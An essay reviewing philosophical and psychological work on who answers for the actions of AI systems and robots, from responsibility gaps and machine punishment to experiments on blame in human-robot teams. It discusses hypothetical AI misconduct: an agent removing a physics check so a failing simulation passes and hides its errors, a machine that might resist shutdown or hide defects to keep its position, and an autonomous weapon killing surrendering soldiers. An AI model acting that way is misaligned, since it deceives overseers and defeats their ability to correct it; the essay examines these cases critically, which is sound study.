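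The two sides may not disagree much about who should answer for AI systems. McCarthy (2023) wrote in *Tools vs. Teammates Discussion* that researchers who call machines "teammates" usually mean it as a design metaphor, which helps them work out which abilities would let a machine "fake" teamwork. If he is right, Endsley and Cooke can agree with Shneiderman that only people are accountable, and the dispute is about which metaphor leads to better machines.

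Miller allows the word "teammate" because people regularly treat machines as teammates anyway. Shneiderman rejects similar reasoning as "Nass's fallacy". He argues that although people may respond socially to robots, it doesn't follow that designers should make robots social. He is right about that, but designers still have to plan for users who will see the machine as a teammate whatever the manual calls it.

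### Dropping both labels

Michael Rayo, an engineer at Ohio State University who took part in McCarthy's discussion, thinks "tool" can be as misleading as "teammate" because it hides how a machine affects a person's thinking once it draws a conclusion from data and presents it to them. He prefers to design for "joint activity", which means starting with the work, such as noticing events and making sense of them, and asking how people and machines can do it together.

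The idea goes back at least to 1985, when David Woods argued for designing people and machines as "joint cognitive systems". McCarthy gives a more recent example from a study of chemical compounds, in which chemists alone were right about 66 per cent of the time and a machine alone about 72 per cent. Accuracy rose to about 76 per cent when the chemists' intuition guided the machine's data-gathering.

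A joint score doesn't show who should answer for the remaining errors. An inquiry would still need to know what the chemist and the machine each contributed. But Rayo's point helps judge whether blame is fair. Suppose the rescue robot wrongly marks the storeroom green on the team's map and the leader decides to move on. She was formally in control, but the map affected what she noticed and whether she thought there was anything left to decide. Calling the robot her tool makes the decision sound more like hers than it was. Testing people and robots together could show whether leaders usually catch such mistakes, which would help an inquiry decide how much to blame her.

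The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* has since published a set of essays on the dispute, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (online June 2025, June 2026 issue). The question in the title is about how to design AI, and the answer can be a matter of degree. An AI agent could be tool-like by waiting for approval before it deletes anything, and teammate-like by warning its user about a problem she hasn't noticed.

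### Whether "tool" follows

A machine isn't a tool just because people must answer for what it does. Parents may have to pay for a window that their small child breaks, and a military commander may have to answer for what soldiers do. Nobody concludes that the child or the soldiers are tools. The child is the closer comparison to a machine, because soldiers can also answer for themselves and a small child can't.

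In the ordinary sense, a tool does what its user directs and does it fairly predictably. Shneiderman wants designers to build this kind of machine. An AI agent whose steps surprise its user is not much like a tool in this sense, although people must still answer for it. If a tool were defined as anything that does things but can't answer for them, AI systems would count as tools, but so would small children and search dogs, and designers could no longer learn anything about control from the word.

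Shneiderman's observation that computers are never liable implies that the machine isn't an accountable member of the team. To show that it isn't a member at all, he would also need to show that every member must be accountable. Evans, Robbins and Bryson come closer to showing this because they define collaboration as requiring similar status, but the example of the parent and child gives a reason to doubt that requirement.

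Shneiderman's argument is stronger as advice to designers. Since a person will have to answer for the machine, designers should build it so that a person fairly can. This advice applies whatever people call the machine. It is awkward for companies that sell AI agents as tools, because if a user can't foresee what an agent will do or check it in time, calling it her tool blames her for something she can't control. The people who chose to sell it in that state are more responsible than she is.

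## The autonomous weapon that cannot be punished

Shneiderman wants designers to build machines for which a person can fairly be held responsible. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that no one could fairly be held responsible for a weapon that chose its own targets. He was writing about war crimes, not teamwork, but he defends in detail the claim that a machine cannot itself be held responsible, and he challenges the reply that the people around it can be.

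### Machines that learn

Andreas Matthias had named the problem three years earlier in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the usual view that responsibility requires control and knowledge. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control because it describes what the device will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame because nobody expects candles to explode.

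A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how hard each crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the decision depended on what the rover had learned on Mars. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error must make some errors. He concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for everything they do, but he thinks giving them up is unrealistic.

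Matthias's examples show that people can lose control over a particular decision, but people still control whether to use the machine. He concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without properly advertising its dangers. This concedes a lot, because a company that knows its product will make unpredictable errors has accepted a risk on other people's behalf. Most of today's AI agents also differ from his rover, because developers usually stop training the underlying model before they release it. But nobody can predict everything these agents will do, so much of the problem remains.

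### Who answers for the bombed column

In Sparrow's example, an aircraft directed by an advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The AI has reasons for the attack, such as a calculation that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and has not mistaken the soldiers for a threat. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

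Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He writes that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that every war has accidents that are nobody's fault. But he thinks armies should not use a type of weapon that typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible. He therefore considers who could be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills.

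The programmers would be at fault if they had been careless. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took on that risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. This argument depends on the premise that people are not responsible for outcomes they could neither control nor predict. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

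Sparrow accepts that a commanding officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. He thinks the officer would not be responsible for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders would influence its decision without determining it. This distinction depends on the premise that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Unpredictability alone can't justify the distinction, since artillery is unpredictable too.

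The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that it can be responsible only if it can be punished, and that it can be punished only if it can suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, damage it or destroy it, but he argues that none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moved us morally. If it later turned out to be innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever qualify. If one did, there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place, because its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death.

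Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but don't understand the moral significance of killing well enough to deserve punishment. He expects the same to be true of autonomous weapons for the foreseeable future. An army could punish the commander anyway, but it would risk punishing someone for a decision they did not make.

The step about the officer is the most doubtful. Sparrow calls its premise an oversimplification in a note, because people can share responsibility for an act by assisting in it or creating the circumstances for it. His comparison with child soldiers also supports holding the officer responsible. In 2012, in its first conviction, the International Criminal Court found a Congolese militia leader guilty of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. The charge concerned his decision to use them, regardless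 of what each child then did. Similarly, an officer who launches a weapon knowing that it may kill prisoners is responsible for taking that risk.

MacIntosh (2017) argues more generally that morality and law already regulate giving tasks to agents we don't directly control. On this view, the main new question about robots is whether they are good enough for someone to give them the task responsibly. A responsibility gap would then remain only where everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still did something nobody could have foreseen.

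### Compensation and retribution

Victims can receive compensation even when nobody is to blame. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher accepts that learning robots make the usual legal tests harder to meet, because these often require that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm. But he thinks lawmakers could solve this with strict liability or a social insurance fund.

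Danaher is more concerned about what he calls the retribution gap. People who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer to punish, and when a robot causes the harm, they may not find one. The robot lacks the moral capacities that would make it culpable. Its makers would deserve retribution only if they had intended the harm, been recklessly indifferent to it or been grossly negligent. He has everyday robots in mind and does not argue against using them.

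Danaher cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms, even when doing so leaves them worse off, as evidence that the desire for retribution is widespread. People also tend to match the punishment to how blameworthy the offender seems. If they can't satisfy their desire for retribution, they may try to punish someone who doesn't deserve it, such as a programmer. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) replies that such intuitions do not justify punishing anyone when no one is clearly to blame. That seems right, but an angry public may still look for a scapegoat.

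### What sanctions are for

Sparrow's claim that punishment requires suffering depends on the purpose of the punishment. He allows in another note that punishment meant to educate or rehabilitate an offender may not require suffering. A machine's inability to suffer therefore rules out some purposes of punishment, but not necessarily all.

Retribution gives wrongdoers what they deserve by making them worse off. If nothing can be good or bad for a machine, nobody can punish it in this way. Destroying a robot makes its owner worse off, and the owner may have done nothing wrong.

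A threat of punishment deters only people who know about it and want to avoid it. A developer can penalise a model for bad behaviour during training, and an AI agent may behave differently when its instructions mention a penalty, but neither gives the machine anything to lose. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that engineers could design robots to learn from the punishment of other robots. But a developer could get the same result without punishment by sending every robot corrected software. A fine or an expensive recall can still deter the people who build and deploy the machines.

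Reform fits machines much better, since developers can retrain them. The Gradient proposes that military robots should have "machine guilt", an internal state that serves the function of human guilt without the pain. The robot would represent that it had acted wrongly, and how seriously, and then change how it judged similar actions. The essay argues that such a robot would deserve blame within the field it was trained for, because it could acknowledge its fault and report that it was changing. It concedes that nobody could strictly punish a robot that can't be harmed, and that designers could have the robot make the same changes as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. If telling it is enough, a sanction adds nothing, and the robot's reform looks more like repair.

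Prevention is easier still. A prison prevents harm by keeping a dangerous person away from potential victims, and a team can prevent harm by switching a robot off or restricting what it can do. This doesn't require the robot to be responsible for anything, any more than closing a faulty elevator does. But switching off one robot leaves the fault in every other machine that runs the same software.

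Punishing someone also expresses a community's condemnation of the act. The Gradient argues that punishing a robot that could deserve it would show enemies that an army took their lives seriously. This is hard to believe if the army can order a replacement the next day. The dead soldiers' relatives might reasonably see destroying the robot as a way to protect the officers who launched it. If those officers were at fault, condemning them would be more convincing.

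Sanctions can therefore serve some of their purposes when applied to machines. Bovens's broad idea of consequences can include retraining and restriction, so it is an overstatement to say that nobody can impose any consequence on a machine. But reform and prevention both happen after something has gone wrong, and much of the value of sanctions lies in how people act because they expect to be sanctioned.

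### Before and after the act

Nathan DeBardeleben builds his argument in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) on this difference in timing. He works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists run physics simulations on supercomputers. He imagines asking an AI agent to rescue a simulation that keeps failing. The agent could get it to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or by removing a check that the results obey the laws of physics. Either change could hide the evidence that the simulation was wrong.

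A scientist tempted to do the same knows that her institution may investigate and limit what she can do in future, and this affects her decision. When the agent does it, people investigate, tighten its permissions and perhaps call the vendor, but the prospect of this does not influence the agent's choice. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry". Better prediction of consequences would not remove it, because the agent might foresee that its change would conceal an error and still make the change if its objective rewarded completion.

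DeBardeleben's argument requires only that today's systems lack a lasting personal stake in what happens to them, so unlike Sparrow, he doesn't need to settle whether machines can suffer or be conscious. He allows that future systems might have such a stake, but doubts that developers should try to create it. A machine that wanted to keep its position might resist being shut down or hide its defects. Employees also hide mistakes to keep their jobs, but employers have more experience catching people who do this than machines.

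One objection is that people don't expect an autopilot to fear punishment, because the law holds the manufacturer and the airline responsible. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but he points out that the prospect of paying damages affects the company, not the agent, so the company still has to create safeguards that stop a bad action in time, such as requiring a separate process to approve any change the agent proposes.

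His argument is conceptual, and he does not measure how much fear of consequences improves people's work. He admits that the pressure is often weak and sometimes unfair. Many scientists would leave the check in place because they care whether the result is true. If training can give an agent a similarly reliable disposition, the asymmetry will matter less often. It will matter most when that disposition fails, since the agent then has no fear of consequences to hold it back.

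### Answering without being to blame

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders had already tried to separate accountability from moral responsibility in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count something as a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, acts with some independence, adapts, and can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mind. They hold that such an agent can be accountable for an evil without being morally responsible for it. Their examples include search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives but treat the search as a game. They propose modifying, disconnecting or deleting artificial agents that cause harm.

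This reply shows that people can identify a machine as the source of a harm and act on that without deciding whether it deserves blame. But Floridi and Sanders use "accountable" in a weaker sense than Bovens does, because the machine doesn't have to explain itself to anyone and their measures amount to reform and prevention. A team that wants its members to justify what they did would get little from this kind of accountability.

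In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that someone of high rank should accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if nothing but this agreement connects that person to the act. The prestige of the office would be the reward for taking on the risk. This partly addresses Sparrow's worry about unfairness, because the officer has agreed to the arrangement.

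An agreement can make someone accountable and liable, but it is less clear that an agreement can make them morally responsible. A person who offers to take the blame for a stranger's crime does not become guilty of it. The officer might well be blameworthy, though, for accepting the post without asking how reliable the weapon was. The proposal gives officers a good reason to ask, but it works less well if they cannot refuse the post, for instance because refusing would end their career.

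### Whether there is a gap

Several philosophers doubt that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), rejects the assumption that commanders lack control over whether an autonomous weapon causes harm, and argues that being in command can itself make them responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, likewise argues that the military chain of command distributes responsibility among people at different levels. Sven Nyholm replies to Sparrow that people collaborate with such machines as supervisors.

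Daniel Tigard denies the gap for a different reason in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He describes responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can extend to new technologies. Peter Königs is more cautious in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022). He asks those who believe in gaps to explain exactly when they occur and why anyone should worry about them.

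*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's position is incoherent because a weapon can't make genuine decisions and yet not be responsible for them. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is a fair answer, because children make genuine decisions without being fully responsible for them. *Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that every responsibility gap is either a case of the problem of many hands or a question of whether a group can be responsible as a group. If so, machines have made an old problem worse rather than creating a new one.

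Another reply treats weapons as engineered products. According to an essay in The Gradient, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller hold that an army may deploy autonomous weapons if they endanger non-combatants less than an all-human army would, and if the risk is as low as technology allows. Similarly, engineers may build a bridge to survive the worst storm in 500 years, and nobody is to blame if a worse one destroys it. The essay objects that an army with unusually well-trained soldiers would still have to ask whether one of them deserved blame for a massacre. This objection works only if the weapon makes choices as a soldier does, so it has little force against current systems.

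These replies make a strong case that somebody will usually be responsible for something, such as a reckless purchase or a missing safeguard. They give less reason to think that this person's fault will match the harm. If a careful officer launches a well-tested weapon and it bombs the surrendering column, the officer may owe the families an explanation without deserving much blame.

Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant, philosophers at the University of Edinburgh, argue in *Find the Gap* (2024) that the responsibility gap with AI comes from a lack of mutual vulnerability. People who blame each other can also hurt each other, whereas AI systems can harm people without being exposed to harm in return. Vallor and Vierkant think the debate has been wrong to locate the gap in a lack of knowledge and control. People also lack full knowledge of why they act and full control over what they do, but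 we still hold each other responsible, partly because doing so helps people become better at acting responsibly. *The Vulnerability Gap*, a Technomoral Futures doctoral project that they supervise, is examining the imbalance in vulnerability between people and AI.

Their diagnosis resembles Groom's point that a robot has no life to risk in a burning building, and it explains why faster or more accurate machines would not solve the problem. It also suggests that people can still seek answers from the organisation using the machine, which can be vulnerable in ways the machine can't, for example by losing customers or a court case. A University of Edinburgh project led by Vallor and the computer scientist Michael Rovatsos looked at how organisations can give answers for what their AI systems do, and built a prototype tool to support that dialogue.

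### From weapons to workplace teams

Sparrow's main conclusion does not apply to most workplaces because it rests on what armies owe to the people they kill, and few errors at work call for the same response. Matthias notes that society sometimes holds no one responsible for an accident and shares the cost through taxes or insurance. Da Silva (2024), in *When to fill responsibility gaps*, argues that a gap needs filling only under certain conditions, including that the harm is more than trivial and that no other means would achieve the same good. A wrongly formatted invoice doesn't meet these conditions, but the case of a man left behind a shelf for six hours probably does if his family can't otherwise find out what happened.

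Workplaces also lack some of the structure that makes the military replies plausible. An army usually knows who gave the order, whereas an AI agent in an office may come from one company, run on another's model and take instructions from three departments, with nobody clearly in command.

The risk of unfairness to the person in charge does carry over, and a human who approves each decision may not remove it. Sparrow observed that a fighter pilot who acts on an AI's reading of the radar relies on decisions the AI has already made. In *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022) apply the same worry to human-machine teams. In one of their scenarios, a pilot attacks a convoy because sensor drones have classed the vehicles as military targets, but they are full of refugees. They argue that when information flows both ways between person and machine, it is hard to say which made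 the decision, so liability should depend on how the two interacted. The rescue leader who moves on because of her robot's map is in much the same position as the pilot.

DeBardeleben's asymmetry applies most directly, since he developed it for ordinary technical work. Colleagues hold each other to account in many small ways, such as complaining or no longer covering for someone who cuts corners. These work because people care about their standing with the others. A team can stop using an unreliable agent, but the agent won't work more carefully to avoid being dropped unless someone has built it to.

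Sparrow argues that a machine can't be responsible, but this doesn't show that it can't be a teammate. His own comparison with child soldiers shows that membership is a separate matter, since they belong to their units even though he thinks they can't be held responsible for what they do. Armies wrong these children by making them members, but the children are still members.

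## Experiments on whom people blame in human-robot teams

Sparrow and his critics ask who deserves blame when a machine does harm. Psychologists have studied whom people actually blame. Their experiments suggest that people do blame machines, but tend to blame them less than a person when both make a mistake. The experiments also suggest that having a machine as a partner can change how responsible people feel for the result.

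### How responsible people feel

*Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004) reports one of the first controlled experiments to compare robot co-workers with human ones. In it, 292 students each collected parts in a mock depot with a partner called Chip. The student read items from a list and took them out of drawers, while Chip gave directions to the right drawer and carried the bins. Chip was either a man, a humanlike robot (with a face, hair and a baseball cap), or the same robot in an angular silver casing. Written instructions described Chip as the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor.

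The robot could not do this work itself, so the man who played the human Chip also steered the robot and spoke through it. About a fifth of the students who worked with a robot suspected something, but leaving them out did not change the pattern of results. After about 20 minutes, the experimenters gave every pair the same scores, ranging from 72 to 100 per cent, so that everyone had both successes and failures to explain. The students then rated, on seven-point scales, how responsible they had felt for the task and how much credit and blame their partner deserved.

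Students felt about as responsible with a robot (4.83 on average) as with a man (4.81), and they blamed the two about equally. The robot's appearance made more difference, with responsibility averaging 5.02 for students who worked with the silver robot and 4.64 for those with the humanlike one. It was highest, at 5.24, when the silver robot was also a subordinate. Hinds and colleagues had expected this, because such a robot looks most like a tool. They recommend machine-like robots when people need to watch for mistakes, and humanlike ones when it would help to lighten a person's burden.

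Shneiderman could cite this result, since people felt more responsible when they worked with the robot that looked like equipment. But the difference was less than half a point, and students did not blame the humanlike robot significantly more. Relying on a partner didn't make people feel less responsible either. Hinds and colleagues checked videotapes to see whether students consulted Chip when something went wrong, such as a shortage of parts, and found almost no correlation between consulting Chip and feeling responsible.

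Unexpectedly, students blamed robots labeled as supervisors more than those labeled as peers or subordinates (3.83, compared with 3.07 and 3.13) and gave them less credit. Hinds and colleagues compare this to the *Dilbert* comic strip, in which the boss is undeserving and at fault for most things. Calling the robot a peer instead of a subordinate barely changed how much blame it received. This is some evidence against the worry that the language of teamwork shifts blame onto machines, although one line of instructions is a weak test of a word that people might use at work every day.

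People often take credit for success and blame others for failure, which psychologists call self-serving bias. Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022), in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, looked for it in 31 students who went on a treasure hunt with a phone app. The researchers introduced the app as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards, they assigned each student a result at random, either first or 68th out of 74 players.

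Winners and losers did not differ significantly, on average, in how much they attributed to the app or to themselves. Less sociable students claimed more control over the game after winning than after losing, but they also attributed less intention to the app after losing, so they weren't simply shifting the blame onto it. The experiment is too small to rule out a self-serving bias, and it hardly measured blame. Students rated whether the app "deliberately acted in the given way" and whether they had felt in control, but someone could think an app acted deliberately and still not blame it for a lost game.

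In the first study of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, participants imagined assessing and approving loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. They then rated their own responsibility for a bad outcome on a slider from 0 ("I am not responsible") to 100 ("I am responsible"). The researchers predicted that people paired with an AI would take more responsibility, and across the four studies, people did assign more responsibility to the human when the teammate was an AI.

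This differs from the depot experiment, where people felt equally responsible whether their partner was a robot or a human. The tasks may explain the difference. Two partners can share the job of collecting parts, but somebody has to approve a loan, and an employee may expect the bank to question her rather than the software. The loan scenario also describes only "an AI system", which need not be a language model, so it is indirect evidence about today's AI agents, which may take many steps that their users never see. What people say they would feel may also differ from what they do. Experiments on accountable operators and on cheating through delegation test behavior more directly.

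### Blaming a robot

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had 40 undergraduates each spend 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanlike robot controlled by a researcher hidden in another room. Robovie made small talk and then ran a scavenger hunt. Students who found seven objects in two minutes were supposed to win $20. All of them found at least seven, but Robovie announced that they had found only five. According to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), most students argued with the robot, and some accused it of lying or cheating.

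In 50-minute interviews, 65 per cent of the students attributed at least some moral accountability to Robovie. They held it less accountable than they would a person, but more accountable than a vending machine. Kahn and colleagues use "accountable" to mean roughly that the robot was to blame. The students who argued with Robovie came closer to holding it to account in Bovens's sense, because they challenged its judgement and wanted it to answer. But they had no obvious way to make it face consequences.

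People are also more or less willing to blame a robot depending on how independent it seems. *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) was an early study of how a robot's autonomy and transparency affect blame. Safety+Health's *Who (or what) gets blamed when robots are involved* reports a later study in which psychologists at North Carolina State University asked 164 people to read about workplace failures by human-robot teams. Readers usually blamed the worker if the worker was operating the robot, but usually blamed the robot if it worked on its own and the worker only monitored it. In an NC State press release, one of the psychologists asked whether employers want robots that people can blame, since this could make it harder to hold employees accountable.

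In experiments reported in *Hazardous machinery*, people blamed machines involved in accidents more when they were described as "autonomous robots" instead of "machines". They also blamed a sophisticated military robot more than a simpler one for a civilian's death. But they blamed the humans responsible for the machines' safe operation about equally in each case. People therefore seem able to blame a robot more without blaming its operator less.

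These effects probably occur because people imagine some kind of mind behind the machine's behaviour. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021) proposes that people blame AI systems because they think the systems can have guilty states of mind, such as knowingly running a risk. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024) describes a study by the psychologist Minjoo Joo in which people tended to blame an AI more when they perceived its mind as more humanlike. If this is right, AI agents that converse fluently and describe their plans may attract more blame than earlier robots, even if they are no more capable of deserving it.

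### When the person and the machine both make a mistake

The largest of these experiments concern cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described fatal accidents to participants in five studies, with 786, 382, 389, 375 and 2,000 people. In most scenarios, a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. One was the main driver, and the other was supposed to step in if the main driver made an error.

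In some scenarios, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the second driver for this error, and it made little difference whether that driver was a person or a machine. In other scenarios, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both were at fault. Participants then blamed the machine less than the person, regardless of which was the main driver.

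Participants in one study blamed a machine less when a person shared responsibility for the driving. A fully automated car that hit and killed a pedestrian scored 75.6 out of 100 on a combined rating of blame and causing the death. The machine's score fell to 59.5 when a person was supposed to be monitoring it, and to 48.5 when the person was driving and the machine was the backup. Participants rated the person and the machine separately, so they could have blamed both fully. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will react in the same way and put too little pressure on manufacturers to make cars safer.

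People blame the machine less than the person, but how much less is uncertain. The difference was about 17 points in each of the first two studies and about 11 points in the fourth, which presented the accident as a realistic newspaper article. When the researchers repeated the fourth study with 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population, the difference fell to 2.6 points. That was still statistically significant, but probably too small to decide many cases.

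In the workplace scenarios, readers usually blamed an autonomous robot and not the worker monitoring it. The results from Awad and colleagues may differ because they made it explicit that the monitor should have intervened and didn't. People may be more willing to blame someone who clearly failed at a job than someone who merely happened to be watching. If so, an organisation that tells people exactly what to check will also affect how much blame they get when the machine fails.

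Awad and colleagues don't know why people blame the machine less. They suggest one possible reason, based on research into how people explain events. People find a voluntary act a better explanation than a physical cause, and they may see the car's software as something between the two. If so, people might blame machines more when they seem more like agents, which would fit the findings about "autonomous robots". In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham point out that researchers still know little about how people divide blame when a person and a machine both act autonomously, with neither supervising the other.

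All five car studies asked people to judge invented accidents as outsiders. Awad and colleagues argue that hypothetical cases are a better guide to how people judge others than to how they would act themselves, but accept that real accidents come with upsetting details and public argument. Teammates also differ from these outside judges because they have worked with the machine. They know its habits, may have relied on it for months and may need to defend their own part in the failure.

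### Robots that assign blame

A machine can also influence whom people blame by assigning blame itself. In the experiment by Groom and colleagues, participants taught a robot their personal preferences. The robot then performed poorly and blamed the participant, the team or itself. Participants reacted strongly against the robot that blamed them, and preferred the one that blamed itself to the other two.

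That experiment left open whether people mind a robot blaming them if the robot is right. Van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf (2021), in *I think you are doing a bad job!*, tested this with 60 young adults and Pepper, a humanoid robot. Each participant took turns with Pepper counting objects in pictures, and a screen then ranked their team sixth and showed which of them had scored lower. Pepper then said either "I think I am doing a bad job" or "I think you are doing a bad job". For half of the participants, the scores on the screen contradicted what Pepper said.

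Participants rated the robot as friendlier and more trustworthy when it blamed itself, and they were more willing to work with it again. Whether the blame was correct made no significant difference to any of these ratings. Whom the robot blamed did not significantly affect how reliable people thought it was. In a second round, the robot contradicted most of their answers, and people were slightly more inclined to adopt its answer if it had blamed itself earlier, but this difference was not statistically significant.

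People seem to like a robot that takes the blame, even when the robot isn't at fault. Van der Hoorn and colleagues suggest that participants may have found a false accusation funny because losing had so little consequence for them. They also cite Kim and Hinds as finding that when a robot gives negative feedback, explaining it doesn't make people disapprove of it less.

This creates a problem for anyone who hopes that machines can provide answerability. A company that wants people to like its product has a reason to make it apologise, and the machine loses nothing by apologising. But an account is useful to a team only if it is true. If the rescue robot says it missed the man behind the shelf when the leader had told it to skip that corner, the team doesn't learn what to change, and the leader avoids a question she ought to answer. A robot that correctly named her mistake would be more useful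 to an inquiry, but on this evidence her team would like it less.

### Being blamed and being blameworthy

A person can be blamed without being blameworthy, that is, without deserving the blame. When a storm delays a flight, passengers may angrily blame an airline clerk, but the clerk would not be blameworthy even if 65 per cent of the passengers joined in.

The Robovie experiment shows even more clearly that people can sincerely blame a machine for a decision that a human made. A researcher in another room controlled the robot when it announced the wrong score, and the researcher's colleagues had planned the deception. If anyone wronged the students, it was these people, yet most students blamed the robot. Their mistake was understandable, since the researchers had set out to mislead them.

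An AI agent today chooses many of its own steps, so blaming it is less obviously a mistake than blaming a remote-controlled robot. But it deserves blame only if it has the relevant capacities, such as understanding that what it did was wrong. A survey of people's reactions can show that people believe the machine has those capacities, or react as if it did, but not that it actually has them.

Tigard might give these reactions more weight. If responsibility is a flexible set of practices, as he argues, a widespread habit of blaming machines could be the start of a new practice. But existing practices include standards for when blame is out of place. Most people stop blaming someone when they learn that the person had no control over what happened. The students would probably have stopped blaming Robovie if they had learned about the hidden researcher, which suggests that they too would distinguish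 between blaming the robot and being right to blame it.

It is also unclear what participants mean when they give a machine 60 points of blame. Awad and colleagues consider several possibilities. Participants may think that the machine itself should be punished. They may be using the car to stand for the company that made it, which would explain why the two received similar ratings. Or they may mean only that the machine caused the harm, as when people blame a forest fire for driving residents from their homes. Only the first would conflict with Sparrow's claim that machines can't be responsible, and it would show only that many people disagree with him.

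Misplaced blame can still have serious effects. UNC's *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame* describes researchers' concern that robots could shield the people and companies ultimately responsible for programming and directing them. Nissenbaum had the same worry about blaming the computer, and Kahn's students show how easily it could happen. The results in *Hazardous machinery* are more reassuring, because people blamed the human operators just as much when they also blamed the robot. But operators are easy to picture in an accident report, so the experiment is weaker evidence about companies, whose decisions may have come years earlier and may never appear in the description of the accident.

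### Whether blame leads to rejection

Groom and Nass predicted that people would reject robots as teammates. The students in the Robovie experiment were willing to blame the robot but did not reject it. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* reports that 63 per cent said they could generally trust Robovie, 70 per cent believed it could be their friend, and 78 per cent would forgive it if it upset them, though only 5 per cent thought it could be an intimate friend. One student, describing the appeal of talking to it, said, "I almost said 'someone,' but I realized Robovie's not a someone."

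People can accept a robot and still blame it, because they usually blame those from whom they expect something. Forgiving a vending machine makes little sense, since forgiving implies that the other party did wrong. The students' answers suggest that many of them had begun to treat the robot as a partner, at least for the afternoon. The results from the depot are consistent with this. Students there relied heavily on both human partners and robots, though somewhat more on the humans (4.73 out of 5, compared with 4.50 for robots).

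These experiments give some reason to doubt that people will reject machines from the start. They provide much less evidence about what happens after a serious failure, where Groom's prediction is most plausible. Most of the participants who met a robot were students, and participants spent only a short time with it and stood to lose $20 or the chance of a €10 gift card. A student can forgive a robot for such a loss without having to depend on it again, but the three rescuers would have to decide whether to send their robot into the next building.

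## The automated car as a collaborator under human supervision

In the car experiments, participants divided blame between a person and a machine that shared the driving. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2017) asks who is actually responsible when such a machine harms someone, and argues that it is nearly always one or more humans. He thinks Sparrow and others found a responsibility gap because they pictured the machine as acting on its own. In his view, it acts together with people who initiate its actions, supervise it and can stop it.

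He begins with two crashes. On Valentine's Day 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California. Nobody was hurt. People had always blamed human drivers for earlier collisions, but this time Google said, "We clearly bear some responsibility", and promised to make its software better at predicting what buses and other large vehicles would do.

In May of the same year, a Tesla Model S in "autopilot" mode hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, killing the man in the Tesla. Tesla expressed sympathy for his family but said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". It also promised to improve the car's ability to detect moving objects in strong sunlight. Nyholm takes this as a partial admission that the product helped to cause the death, although Tesla denied being responsible in any other sense.

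### Grades of agency

Nyholm agrees that it makes sense to call these cars agents, but asks what sort of agents they are. He sorts agents by what they can do into four grades, each of which may apply only within a limited domain such as traffic.

An agent with basic agency pursues a goal guided by its picture of its surroundings. Nyholm borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a simple robot that moves around a room, looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. Principled agency adds rules about how the agent may pursue the goal. A footballer, for example, wants the ball in the net but may not pick it up unless he is the goalkeeper. Supervised and deferential agency adds an authority, such as a referee, who watches the agent and can stop it or take control.

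Responsible agency also requires that the agent can understand criticism of what it does, and can defend or change its conduct on the basis of principles. Nyholm distinguishes this from merely being under an authority. For example, a player whom the referee sends off has to leave, whatever he thinks of the decision. Responsible agents can maintain their position by appealing to principles that they think others could accept too. They are equal enough to owe each other justifications, so they can't simply order each other around.

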